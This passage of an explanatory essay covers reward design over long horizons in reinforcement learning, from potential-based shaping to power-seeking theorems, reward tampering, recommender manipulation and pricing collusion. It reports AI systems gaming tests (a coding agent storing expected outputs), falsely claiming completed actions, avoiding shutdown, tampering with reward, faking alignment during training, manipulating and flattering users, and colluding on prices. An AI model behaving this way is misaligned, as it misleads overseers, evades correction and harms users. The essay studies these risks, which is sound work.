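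Researchers call such extra rewards for partial progress "shaping rewards." In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also treat the reward for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, and say it changed the best policy from racing to circling.

### Bonuses that cannot pay for a loop

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which reward bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper show how a bonus can change it, using a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions toward a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every move forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle scores more the longer it goes back and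 forth before reaching the goal.

The solution is to give every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising that state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ is 1, a step forward still earns the 3-point bonus, but a step back now loses 3 points. A trip forward and back loses 2 points overall, the same as without the bonus.

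The same cancellation happens on any path. Adding up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they cancel. The total bonus then depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank. In runs that end, the final state needs a potential of zero. Otherwise its term would remain in the total and raise the return for some endings relative to others.

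Without the γ in the formula, the agent could again gain points by going in a loop. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of just Φ(s′) − Φ(s), moving from a potential of 0 to 3 and back would earn 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 points. With the γ included, it earns 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

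Potential-based shaping still helps because it changes where learning starts. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates of future reward. A good potential is therefore a good guess at the value function, such as the negative distance to the goal.

The method cannot repair the underlying reward, because it preserves the best policy for that reward, whether or not the designers would like it. In the invented race, the 10 points per lap are part of that reward, so circling still beats finishing above γ ≈ 0.9895 under any potential. A designer could delete those points and use the distance along the course as a potential, but only after recognising that the purpose is to finish. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications in robotics have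 relied on simpler bonuses that do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Some developers train a process reward model to score each step of a written solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a language model could get an excessively high return from these scores by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. As with potentials, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so further steps cannot add to it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts 0.3 points when the scoring model flags circular reasoning in a solution that never reaches the exact answer. That penalty works only if the scoring model detects the repetition, which the first remedy does not require.

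### More steps, more chances to find an exploit

A long run also gives an agent more chances to stumble on a flaw in its reward. If each step has a probability p of turning up an exploit, the probability of finding at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% over 100 steps, 10% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. A tester who watched one 100-step run would almost certainly miss an exploit that is more likely than not to appear in a run of 10,000 steps.

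The formula assumes that the steps are independent, with the same chance of an exploit at each step whatever happened before. Real loopholes may cluster in a few tasks. If only one task in ten has a loophole, and each step in such a task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, the average chance per step is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance of an exploit over 10,000 steps on a randomly chosen task is about 10%, because nine tasks in ten have no loophole.

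Learning, by contrast, raises the chance per step after the first finds. A round of training with 1,000 runs of 100 steps covers 100,000 steps. At the original odds of 1 in 10,000 per step, that yields about ten finds, even though each run has only a 1% chance. Each find earns extra reward, so training makes the actions that led to it more likely, and a rare accident can become the agent's usual behavior.

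When a search keeps the highest-scoring attempt, a single attempt that exploits the scoring can decide the result. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then scored the results on hidden tests that combined the same features. In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt in the same run stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program selected it over the real compiler.

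Across all the tasks, the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. This is weak evidence for the repeated-opportunity argument, because program size is only a rough stand-in for the length of a run and left most of the variation in the gap unexplained. Deliberate exploits were also rare. Far more often, features that worked separately failed in combination, which may reflect limited skill as much as a flawed reward. However, Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches did not close the gap and widened it in several settings.

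*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied length more directly by giving 13 models from 2024 and 2025 chains of one to seven dependent steps, each a small task. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. If each step had added an independent chance of an exploit, the rate would have risen smoothly. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses hidden data. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

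Task difficulty also affects how often agents use exploits. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder without adding new exploits, the exploit rate rose in all 13 models. Longer tasks are usually harder, so if exploits increase with task length, the greater number of opportunities may not be the only cause.

### Plans whose early steps earn nothing

A longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to give up reward now for a larger gain later. Suppose ordinary work earns 1 point per step, while another plan earns nothing for 50 steps and 2 points per step after that. Ordinary work returns 1/(1−γ) and the plan returns 2γ⁵⁰/(1−γ), so the plan is better when γ⁵⁰ exceeds one half, which requires γ above about 0.986. At γ = 0.98, ordinary work returns 50 points and the plan about 36, while at γ = 0.99 they return 100 and about 121.

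During those 50 steps, the agent might read files, change a setting and install a tool, all of which a reviewer would allow. The reward log wouldn't reveal a problem, because it shows only that the agent is getting less reward than usual. A monitor can't simply flag unrewarded preparation either, since good work often looks the same. For example, a programmer who spends the morning reading code before changing any of it also gives up quick progress for a better result.

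A long horizon makes such a plan worth following, but the agent still has to find it. An agent choosing at random between two actions at each of 50 steps would pick the right sequence about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so trial and error alone will rarely find the plan without intermediate rewards. Language models have an advantage because their training text contains a lot about how software and tests work, so they can put together a long sequence of steps without first finding it by chance.

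A shortcut can take dozens of steps and still be much less work than the task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take hours, reports several attempted exploits that took 30 to 40 steps or more. These attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same tasks, though none earned any reward.

### What a final score leaves out

The single reward at the end of a long task usually depends only on the final result. Two runs that leave the same files behind get the same score, even if one agent asked for permission along the way and the other acted without it. Simple training methods then reinforce every step of both runs. With γ = 1, the length of a run makes no difference either, though a γ below 1 would favor the shorter run.

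Yang and colleagues used γ = 1 for Tencent's terminal agent. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably, since a longer run could pass more tests and the extra turns did not reduce the reward. The main 122-billion-parameter model did not show the same growth.

Tencent's method does distinguish between steps to some extent. A second network learns to predict the final score from the run so far, and a step earns credit if the run turns out better than the network predicted before that step. This helps identify which steps made the tests pass, but a step that helps by breaking a rule earns credit like any other helpful step.

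It can be impossible to tell from a log whether a step even helped. Zhang proves this with an abstract case, which can be illustrated with a server. Suppose an agent restarts the server exactly when it has a fault that the log does not record, and every run succeeds. It may be that restarting always works, while leaving the server alone works only when there is no fault. Or it may be that leaving it alone always works, while restarting works only when there is a fault. On average, restarting helps in the first case and hurts in the second, but the logs are identical. To find out which is true, someone has to restore the same starting state, including the hidden fault, and try both actions.

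*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how much an outcome check can miss. Three language models acted as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and GPT-5 judged the full record of each run. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as misstating company policy or claiming an action that the agent had not taken. The exact share is uncertain because GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested and a manual review found flaws in the benchmark's tasks.

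Scoring the steps as well as the outcome restores some of this information. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents whose runs take tens to hundreds of steps, using a model to grade intermediate steps against a rubric. If developers add such grades to the reward as plain bonuses, agents may again collect partial credit by repeating themselves. Potential-based bonuses would prevent that, but they don't change how any policies rank against each other, so an agent that skips a required check would still do as well as one that carries it out. To make the improper route score worse, developers have to penalise it in the reward itself, so they need to know which routes are improper.

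## Keeping options open and securing the reward

Some improper routes are easier to foresee because they help with almost any goal. For example, an agent has to stay in operation whether it is trying to win a race or book a flight. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals will therefore pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including survival and resources. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

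### Counting the rewards that favor each branch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into a question of counting. They hold the environment fixed, vary the reward, and ask how many reward functions make each action the best one. A small invented graph shows how this works:

```
          /-- left room ----- A (shut down)
start ---<
          \                   /-- B
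           \-- right room ---<--- C
                              \-- D
```

Each end state lasts forever and gives its own reward at every step. If γ is very close to 1, the rewards in the rooms hardly matter, and the best policy goes to whichever end state gives the highest reward. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among A, B, C and D. The highest reward falls on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18. The best policy therefore turns right in three-quarters of the arrangements, whatever the four numbers are.

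The proof for larger environments works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes turning left the best choice, swapping the rewards of A and B makes turning right the best choice. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many functions favor right as favor left. Swapping A with C or D gives more functions that favor right, which explains the three-to-one ratio.

Turner and colleagues prove the general result for agents that maximise average reward per step in an environment with finitely many states. It applies when an agent chooses between two branches and the first offers a matching copy of every long-run state distribution available on the second, and possibly more. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favor the first branch as favor the second. Shutdown is usually a single end state from which the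 agent can reach nothing else, so most rearrangements favor avoiding it. The paper's example is Pac-Man without its usual score. If a ghost waits on the left, turning left leads only to a "game over" screen, while other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns open. Most reward functions then favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

The horizon matters because the extra options lie in the future. Suppose each room and end state in the graph has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The table shows the share of reward functions that favor turning right, first for the graph as drawn and then for a version with 100 rooms in a row on each side before the end states.

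| γ | One room on each side | 100 rooms on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.97 | 75% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 75% |

At γ = 0, only the next room counts, so the two sides are equally likely to be better. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, so being able to choose among end states 100 steps away gives the agent almost no reason to turn right.

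The theorem describes where the best policies end up, but not how they get there, so a robot that avoids staying in one spot for ever may still pass through it. It is also not true by definition that the best policies seek power. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power as the average return an agent could achieve from it across many reward functions. In one of their small environments, the action that led to more power was best for only a third of random reward functions, because large gains under a few reward functions can raise the average.

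### From the best policy to a trained one

Few trained agents have an optimal policy, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the result does not require one. The decision procedure only needs to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its reward or another parameter can redirect its choice to many different outcomes. A range of procedures are retargetable, including some that learn by exploring.

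Training also rules out most possible rewards, so a trained agent's goal is not a random draw from all of them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examined how much of the power-seeking tendency remains. They consider every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level during training. Its training behavior fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end", and learning the wrong one is an example of goal misgeneralisation.

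Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can either accept or avoid shutdown. It never visited the states reachable from there during training, so training doesn't constrain their rewards, and swapping those rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, the shutdown state must have a high reward, which the agent collects once. Swapping that reward with the reward of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes avoiding shutdown the best choice. With n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, which is 75% for three states and 99% for 99.

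A state counts toward n only if its visits, each discounted by its delay, add up to more than one. If an agent first reaches a state after 20 steps and can revisit it every 10 steps after that, the discounted visits add up to about 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 8.6 at γ = 0.99, so the state counts only for the agent with the longer horizon.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind the result. The agent must learn a goal at all, and training must pick that goal at random from those compatible with the training rewards. The environment must be finite, γ must be high, and no reward can be negative. If the agent instead lost a point at each step, shutdown would stop the losses. Finally, the agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it met in training. This requires a severe break from training, whereas a coding agent that moves to another company's server still meets familiar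 commands and files.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the goal is chosen at random. A training method may strongly favor some compatible goals over others, and the count does not reflect this.

### From "most rewards" to "likely in practice"

Power may not be worth pursuing even if it is useful for most goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of extreme wealth. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail.

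Suppose an attempt to turn right in the graph fails one time in three and leaves the agent with no reward forever. With random rewards and γ close to 1, the share of reward functions for which the attempt is optimal falls from 75% to 50%. If the attempt fails more often than that, shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

Gallow also shows that going right is best for 75% of reward functions in the original example only because the agent can later choose between B, C and D. In a one-off choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. If chance rather than the agent chose between B, C and D, going right would again be best for only half of the reward functions.

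Gallow accepts that random desires bias an agent toward acts that leave more choices for later, leave less to chance, or preserve its current desires. But these biases do not amount to a bias toward survival or resources. For example, keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

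Another objection is that the formal models describe outcomes too coarsely. An agent that most wants to calculate digits of π may not want to stop calculating to seize more computers. If we count how the agent brought about an outcome as part of that outcome, any act can be the best one under some desires. Gallow proves that in a one-off decision among three acts, the agent has at least a 25% chance of choosing each act.

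*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow upholds, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support a dangerous form of convergence.

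In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that they will. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. Situations that strictly meet this condition are rare, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

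Two options often cannot be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can choose between a veto and a boost. The veto eliminates any one outcome and leaves the others equally likely. The boost raises the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent whose only goal is to avoid one outcome prefers the veto, which rules that outcome out, while the boost leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent whose only goal is to reach one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Predicting the choice therefore requires some knowledge of the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

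The uncertainty shrinks if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-total power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. The theory predicts much less in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be enough to worry about, but he does not argue that the goals of real systems are close to random. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

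Training could also make power more attractive than the theorems suggest. Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake of treating means as ends. If designers make this mistake and reward an agent for acquiring money or computing power, the agent has a direct reason to acquire them.

### A perfect reward and a camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a similar conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) without assuming random goals or a flawed reward. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains their argument through a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering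 in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that a feed of economic data would raise the same issue, because some physical system must always carry the number to the agent.

The agent has to learn what determines its reward. Everything it has seen fits two explanations, that the reward matches the number on the box or that it matches the number the camera records. The argument assumes that the agent has no strong built-in belief that rules out the camera explanation. Designers might try to supply such a belief, but it would be false, since the reward is whatever number the camera records. An agent that already knows how cameras and computers work might infer this without an experiment.

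The next premise is that a rational agent will test the two explanations if it can do so without giving up much reward, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points per step, a test takes one step, and controlling the camera would earn 1 point per step from then on. At γ = 0.99, the extra reward is worth about 40 points, so the test is worthwhile even if the agent gives the camera explanation a 2% chance. At γ = 0.9, the extra reward is worth 3.6 points, so the test is worthwhile only if that chance is at least about 17%. Supervision can remove the incentive to test. If the operators would respond by shutting the agent down for good, the agent at γ = 0.99 would lose 60 points of honest reward to gain at most 40.

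If the test shows that the reward depends on what the camera records, the agent will maximise that. This applies only to agents that can interfere with their own feedback, which excludes a chess program with no access to its scorekeeper.

The next step in the argument is that the agent will never stop protecting the camera, because more energy can always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. The value of extra protection depends on the horizon. Suppose the camera has a one in a million chance of being lost at each step, and the agent receives 1 point per step until then. At γ = 0.99, the danger lowers the agent's expected return by only 0.01%, so to remove it the agent should accept no more than about a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing everything. At γ = 0.9999, the danger lowers the expected return by about 1%, and the agent should accept a risk of up to about 1 in 100. If extra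 protection carries no risk and doesn't otherwise reduce the agent's return, even a tiny gain is a reason to pursue it at any horizon longer than one step.

The conclusion that people would not survive also requires that an agent could gain that much power and would beat humans in direct competition. The Conversation article argues that such an agent would then leave no energy for anyone else, and suggests a possible ban on some long-term planning agents.

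### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe an agent that chooses actions by predicting the reward from each. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorem, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that policy-gradient methods, a common form of training, do not produce such agents. These methods use the reward to adjust the network's internal settings so that actions from high-scoring runs become more likely, but the network may never observe the reward itself. Tencent's terminal agent, for instance, never saw the program that scored its work.

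Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For an agent trained to eat pizza, the test is whether it would give up the pizza to get the reward. Ordinary training cannot reveal this if pizza and reward always come together, just as the box and the camera always show the same number. Cohen and his co-authors expect a capable planner to run experiments that separate the two. Turner thinks that if an agent never experiences reward without pizza, training cannot reinforce that experience, and the agent may keep pursuing pizza.

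The two sides are partly describing different systems. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without building an explicit model of the environment. The agent in the thought experiment is much closer to a model-based agent, which predicts the results of possible plans and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward.

That distinction may blur as agents become more capable. *General agents need world models* proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple tasks must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also cites evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan without a built-in planner. An agent trained by policy gradients might therefore be able to work out where its reward comes from. But being able to predict events does not determine which of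 them the agent pursues, so the proof does not refute Turner's main claim.

Reward hacking in language models is not clear evidence that an agent aims at reward, either. The SpecBench agent that stored the expected outputs in a table passed the visible tests improperly, but it could have done so because it aimed to pass tests or because it aimed to get reward. To tell which, researchers would have to give the agent a choice between passing the tests without getting reward and getting reward while failing the tests.

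An agent could also seek reward as a means to another goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a highly capable agent that has an unintended goal and expects its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. It therefore behaves well during training, and the high reward it earns reinforces that goal. It seeks power openly only once it detects that training is over. Its training scores could match those of an agent that shares its designers' aims.

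## Policies that change the people and markets they act on

Tampering with a camera is one way for an agent to get reward that its designers would not want it to have. If people are part of its environment, it may also get such reward by changing what they like, what they believe or whether they come back. Clicks, watch time and approval measure a person's reaction, but not how the person came to react that way.

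What people see affects what they want later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites research in which exposure to a fake news story made people more likely to think it accurate. Some interests bring in more reward than others, because they lead to more clicks or make people easier to predict. A recommendation that moves someone toward such an interest therefore raises the reward from later recommendations. Training over long trajectories credits the first recommendation with those later gains, so the policy becomes more likely to make it again.

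An invented news app shows why the horizon matters. A reader clicks on 60% of the balanced articles the app offers and on 40% of the outraged ones. But each outraged article has a 2% chance of turning the reader into a fan, who from then on clicks on 90% of them. An agent that optimises one step at a time compares 0.6 with 0.4 and picks the balanced article. An agent with a longer horizon also counts the 2% chance of gaining 0.3 clicks at every later step, which is worth

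0.02 × 0.3 × γ/(1−γ)

Showing outraged articles instead of balanced ones loses 0.2 clicks immediately, but the later gain exceeds that loss when the discount factor γ is above about 0.971, an effective horizon of 34 steps. At γ = 0.9, balanced articles are worth 6.0 clicks in total and outraged ones 4.8. At γ = 0.99, balanced articles are worth 60 clicks and outraged ones 73.

A one-step optimiser can still change people. If it keeps offering readers what they already click on, their interests may narrow. But its objective counts only the immediate reward, so it will not give up a click today to change what readers click on later.

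A policy can also change who its users are. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. The predictions of the outlet's recommender may then look more accurate only because hard-to-predict users have left.

### When a one-step learner behaves as if it had a longer horizon

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They tested whether setting γ to 0 reliably hides the incentive to cause a shift.

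In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 points now and raises it by 1 point at the next step, so it is the better choice when γ is above 0.5 and the worse one when γ is 0. Despite its name, cooperation is the unwanted behavior, because it stands for giving up reward now to create better conditions later.

Ordinary policy-gradient training with γ = 0 almost always produced agents that defected. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Agents that happened to cooperate had improved their own conditions by the time the copies were compared, so they scored higher and their behavior spread. The reward and γ had not changed, but the selection among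 copies had a longer horizon than the learners did.

Even without selection, setting γ = 0 did not always prevent cooperation. In three of five runs, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, still cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly tried cooperation right after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It then credited the current cooperation with a benefit that came from the previous one.

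The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which articles change readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Selecting among 20 copies of the recommender made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the incentive. The result shows that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the reward stays the same. It does not measure how strongly real news changes people, because the researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation.

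Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that each one's investments benefit another learner, removed most of the cooperation in the simple tests. It did not work well in the news recommender.

### Estimating the shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. They tested the idea on simulated users, whose tastes they could read directly. The users all started with similar tastes but would choose more predictably if they had certain other tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting them toward those tastes.

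The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The third set roughly approximates how users' tastes would change if the recommender were not steering them.

| Policy | Scored by current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
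|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy earned 31% more engagement than the one-step policy, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original tastes. The one-step policy moved users in the same direction, though less far. The penalised policy was trained on the sum of all three scores, so its high total is expected. Its engagement is more informative: about 30% lower than the unpenalised long-horizon policy's and 8% lower than the one-step policy's.

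A real company cannot observe its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of recommendations and choices to predict how tastes would change under new policies. The network ranked the policies correctly but greatly overestimated the sum for the harmful one, which was trained against the network without a penalty. The predicted sum for that policy was 7.17 and the true sum was 3.36, compared with 15.15 and 15.52 for the penalised policy. A harmful policy could therefore have passed an absolute safety threshold even though a comparison with other policies would have flagged it.

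The researchers chose a setting that would reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that not all real settings do. Their method also needs a model of how tastes lead to choices, although it still worked fairly well when that model was somewhat wrong.

Later work has generalised the problem but has not settled which preference shifts are acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models an AI whose actions can change a person's reward function, so the person may judge the same event differently afterwards. It argues that existing alignment techniques may encourage questionable influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in a single step and in total. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and the paper notes that the right one depends on a person's culture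 and stage of development.

### What recommenders do to real people

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Field experiments have mostly tested the narrower question of whether changing a feed changes political attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly.

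In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the feed more selectively. For ten days, they showed X users either more or fewer posts expressing hostility toward political opponents. This shifted users' feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

These results are evidence against large, rapid effects of feed ranking on political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about slow changes in taste or habit, which the experiments were too short to follow. Both experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they could not measure how publishers adapt when a ranking rule applies to the whole platform. Neither experiment compared a long-horizon policy with a one-step policy, which is the comparison needed to study the incentive.

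That incentive does not apply to every recommender. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders have traditionally been one-step systems that try to satisfy users' current desires. A one-step recommender can also cause harm, but as a side effect that its training does not reward. Carroll and colleagues list YouTube and Meta among the companies that have led work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and say that this work significantly improved real-world performance. This does not establish how much of either company's output comes from such policies today. In *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, Chen, Wang and Yao (2025) still describe noisy data and reliance on past logs as obstacles to wider use.

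### Training on user approval

Developers use reinforcement learning on deployed chatbots, and some of the reward comes from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied where this could lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

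In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acts as a therapist for users who want support for a harmful habit, and it learned to encourage drug use and violence. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices and to agree with extreme political views. Although the model had been through safety training, harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds.

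The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to pick out these users from their background descriptions and to behave properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and toxicity were no different from those of the original model. Random checks could also miss the problem, since a sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable users.

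Countermeasures only partly helped. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of their trips instead.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a long horizon was not the cause. The booking lie earns approval because the user gives the rating before finding out there is no ticket. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. However, training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence about what a better long-horizon method would produce.

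A milder version of this problem reached the public on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed in some cases.

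OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. By Sunday, April 27, it could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

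The trials failed to catch the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A long-term measure would penalize a lie that a user discovers the next day, but it would also reward a model for making its users easier to satisfy, which is the incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe. Lengthening the horizon therefore fixes one problem but introduces another, unless the reward also accounts for how users change.

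Meta trains its social chatbots over a short horizon and selects between versions over a longer one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reinforcement learning optimized each reply separately, using a reward model trained mainly on which replies annotators found more engaging. Meta then tested each new version against the current one on real users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged.

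Choosing versions by a week's engagement resembles population-based training, though with far fewer candidates and rounds. It can favor a version that people return to because the conversation is good or because they have become dependent on it, and engagement figures do not show which. The one version that failed shows a more familiar problem, over-optimizing a proxy. On user conversations, the reward model preferred that version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep that preference rate below 65%.

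### Sellers that learn not to undercut each other

A pricing program also changes its market, because the price it sets today affects the prices its rivals set tomorrow. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning sellers in a simulated market. In each round, each seller chose one of 15 prices based only on the previous round's prices and received its own profit as its reward. The discount factor was 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 rounds. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

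The benchmark was the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. A perfect cartel would earn considerably more. The sellers ended up with an average of 70% to 90% of that extra profit, depending on the learning settings.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

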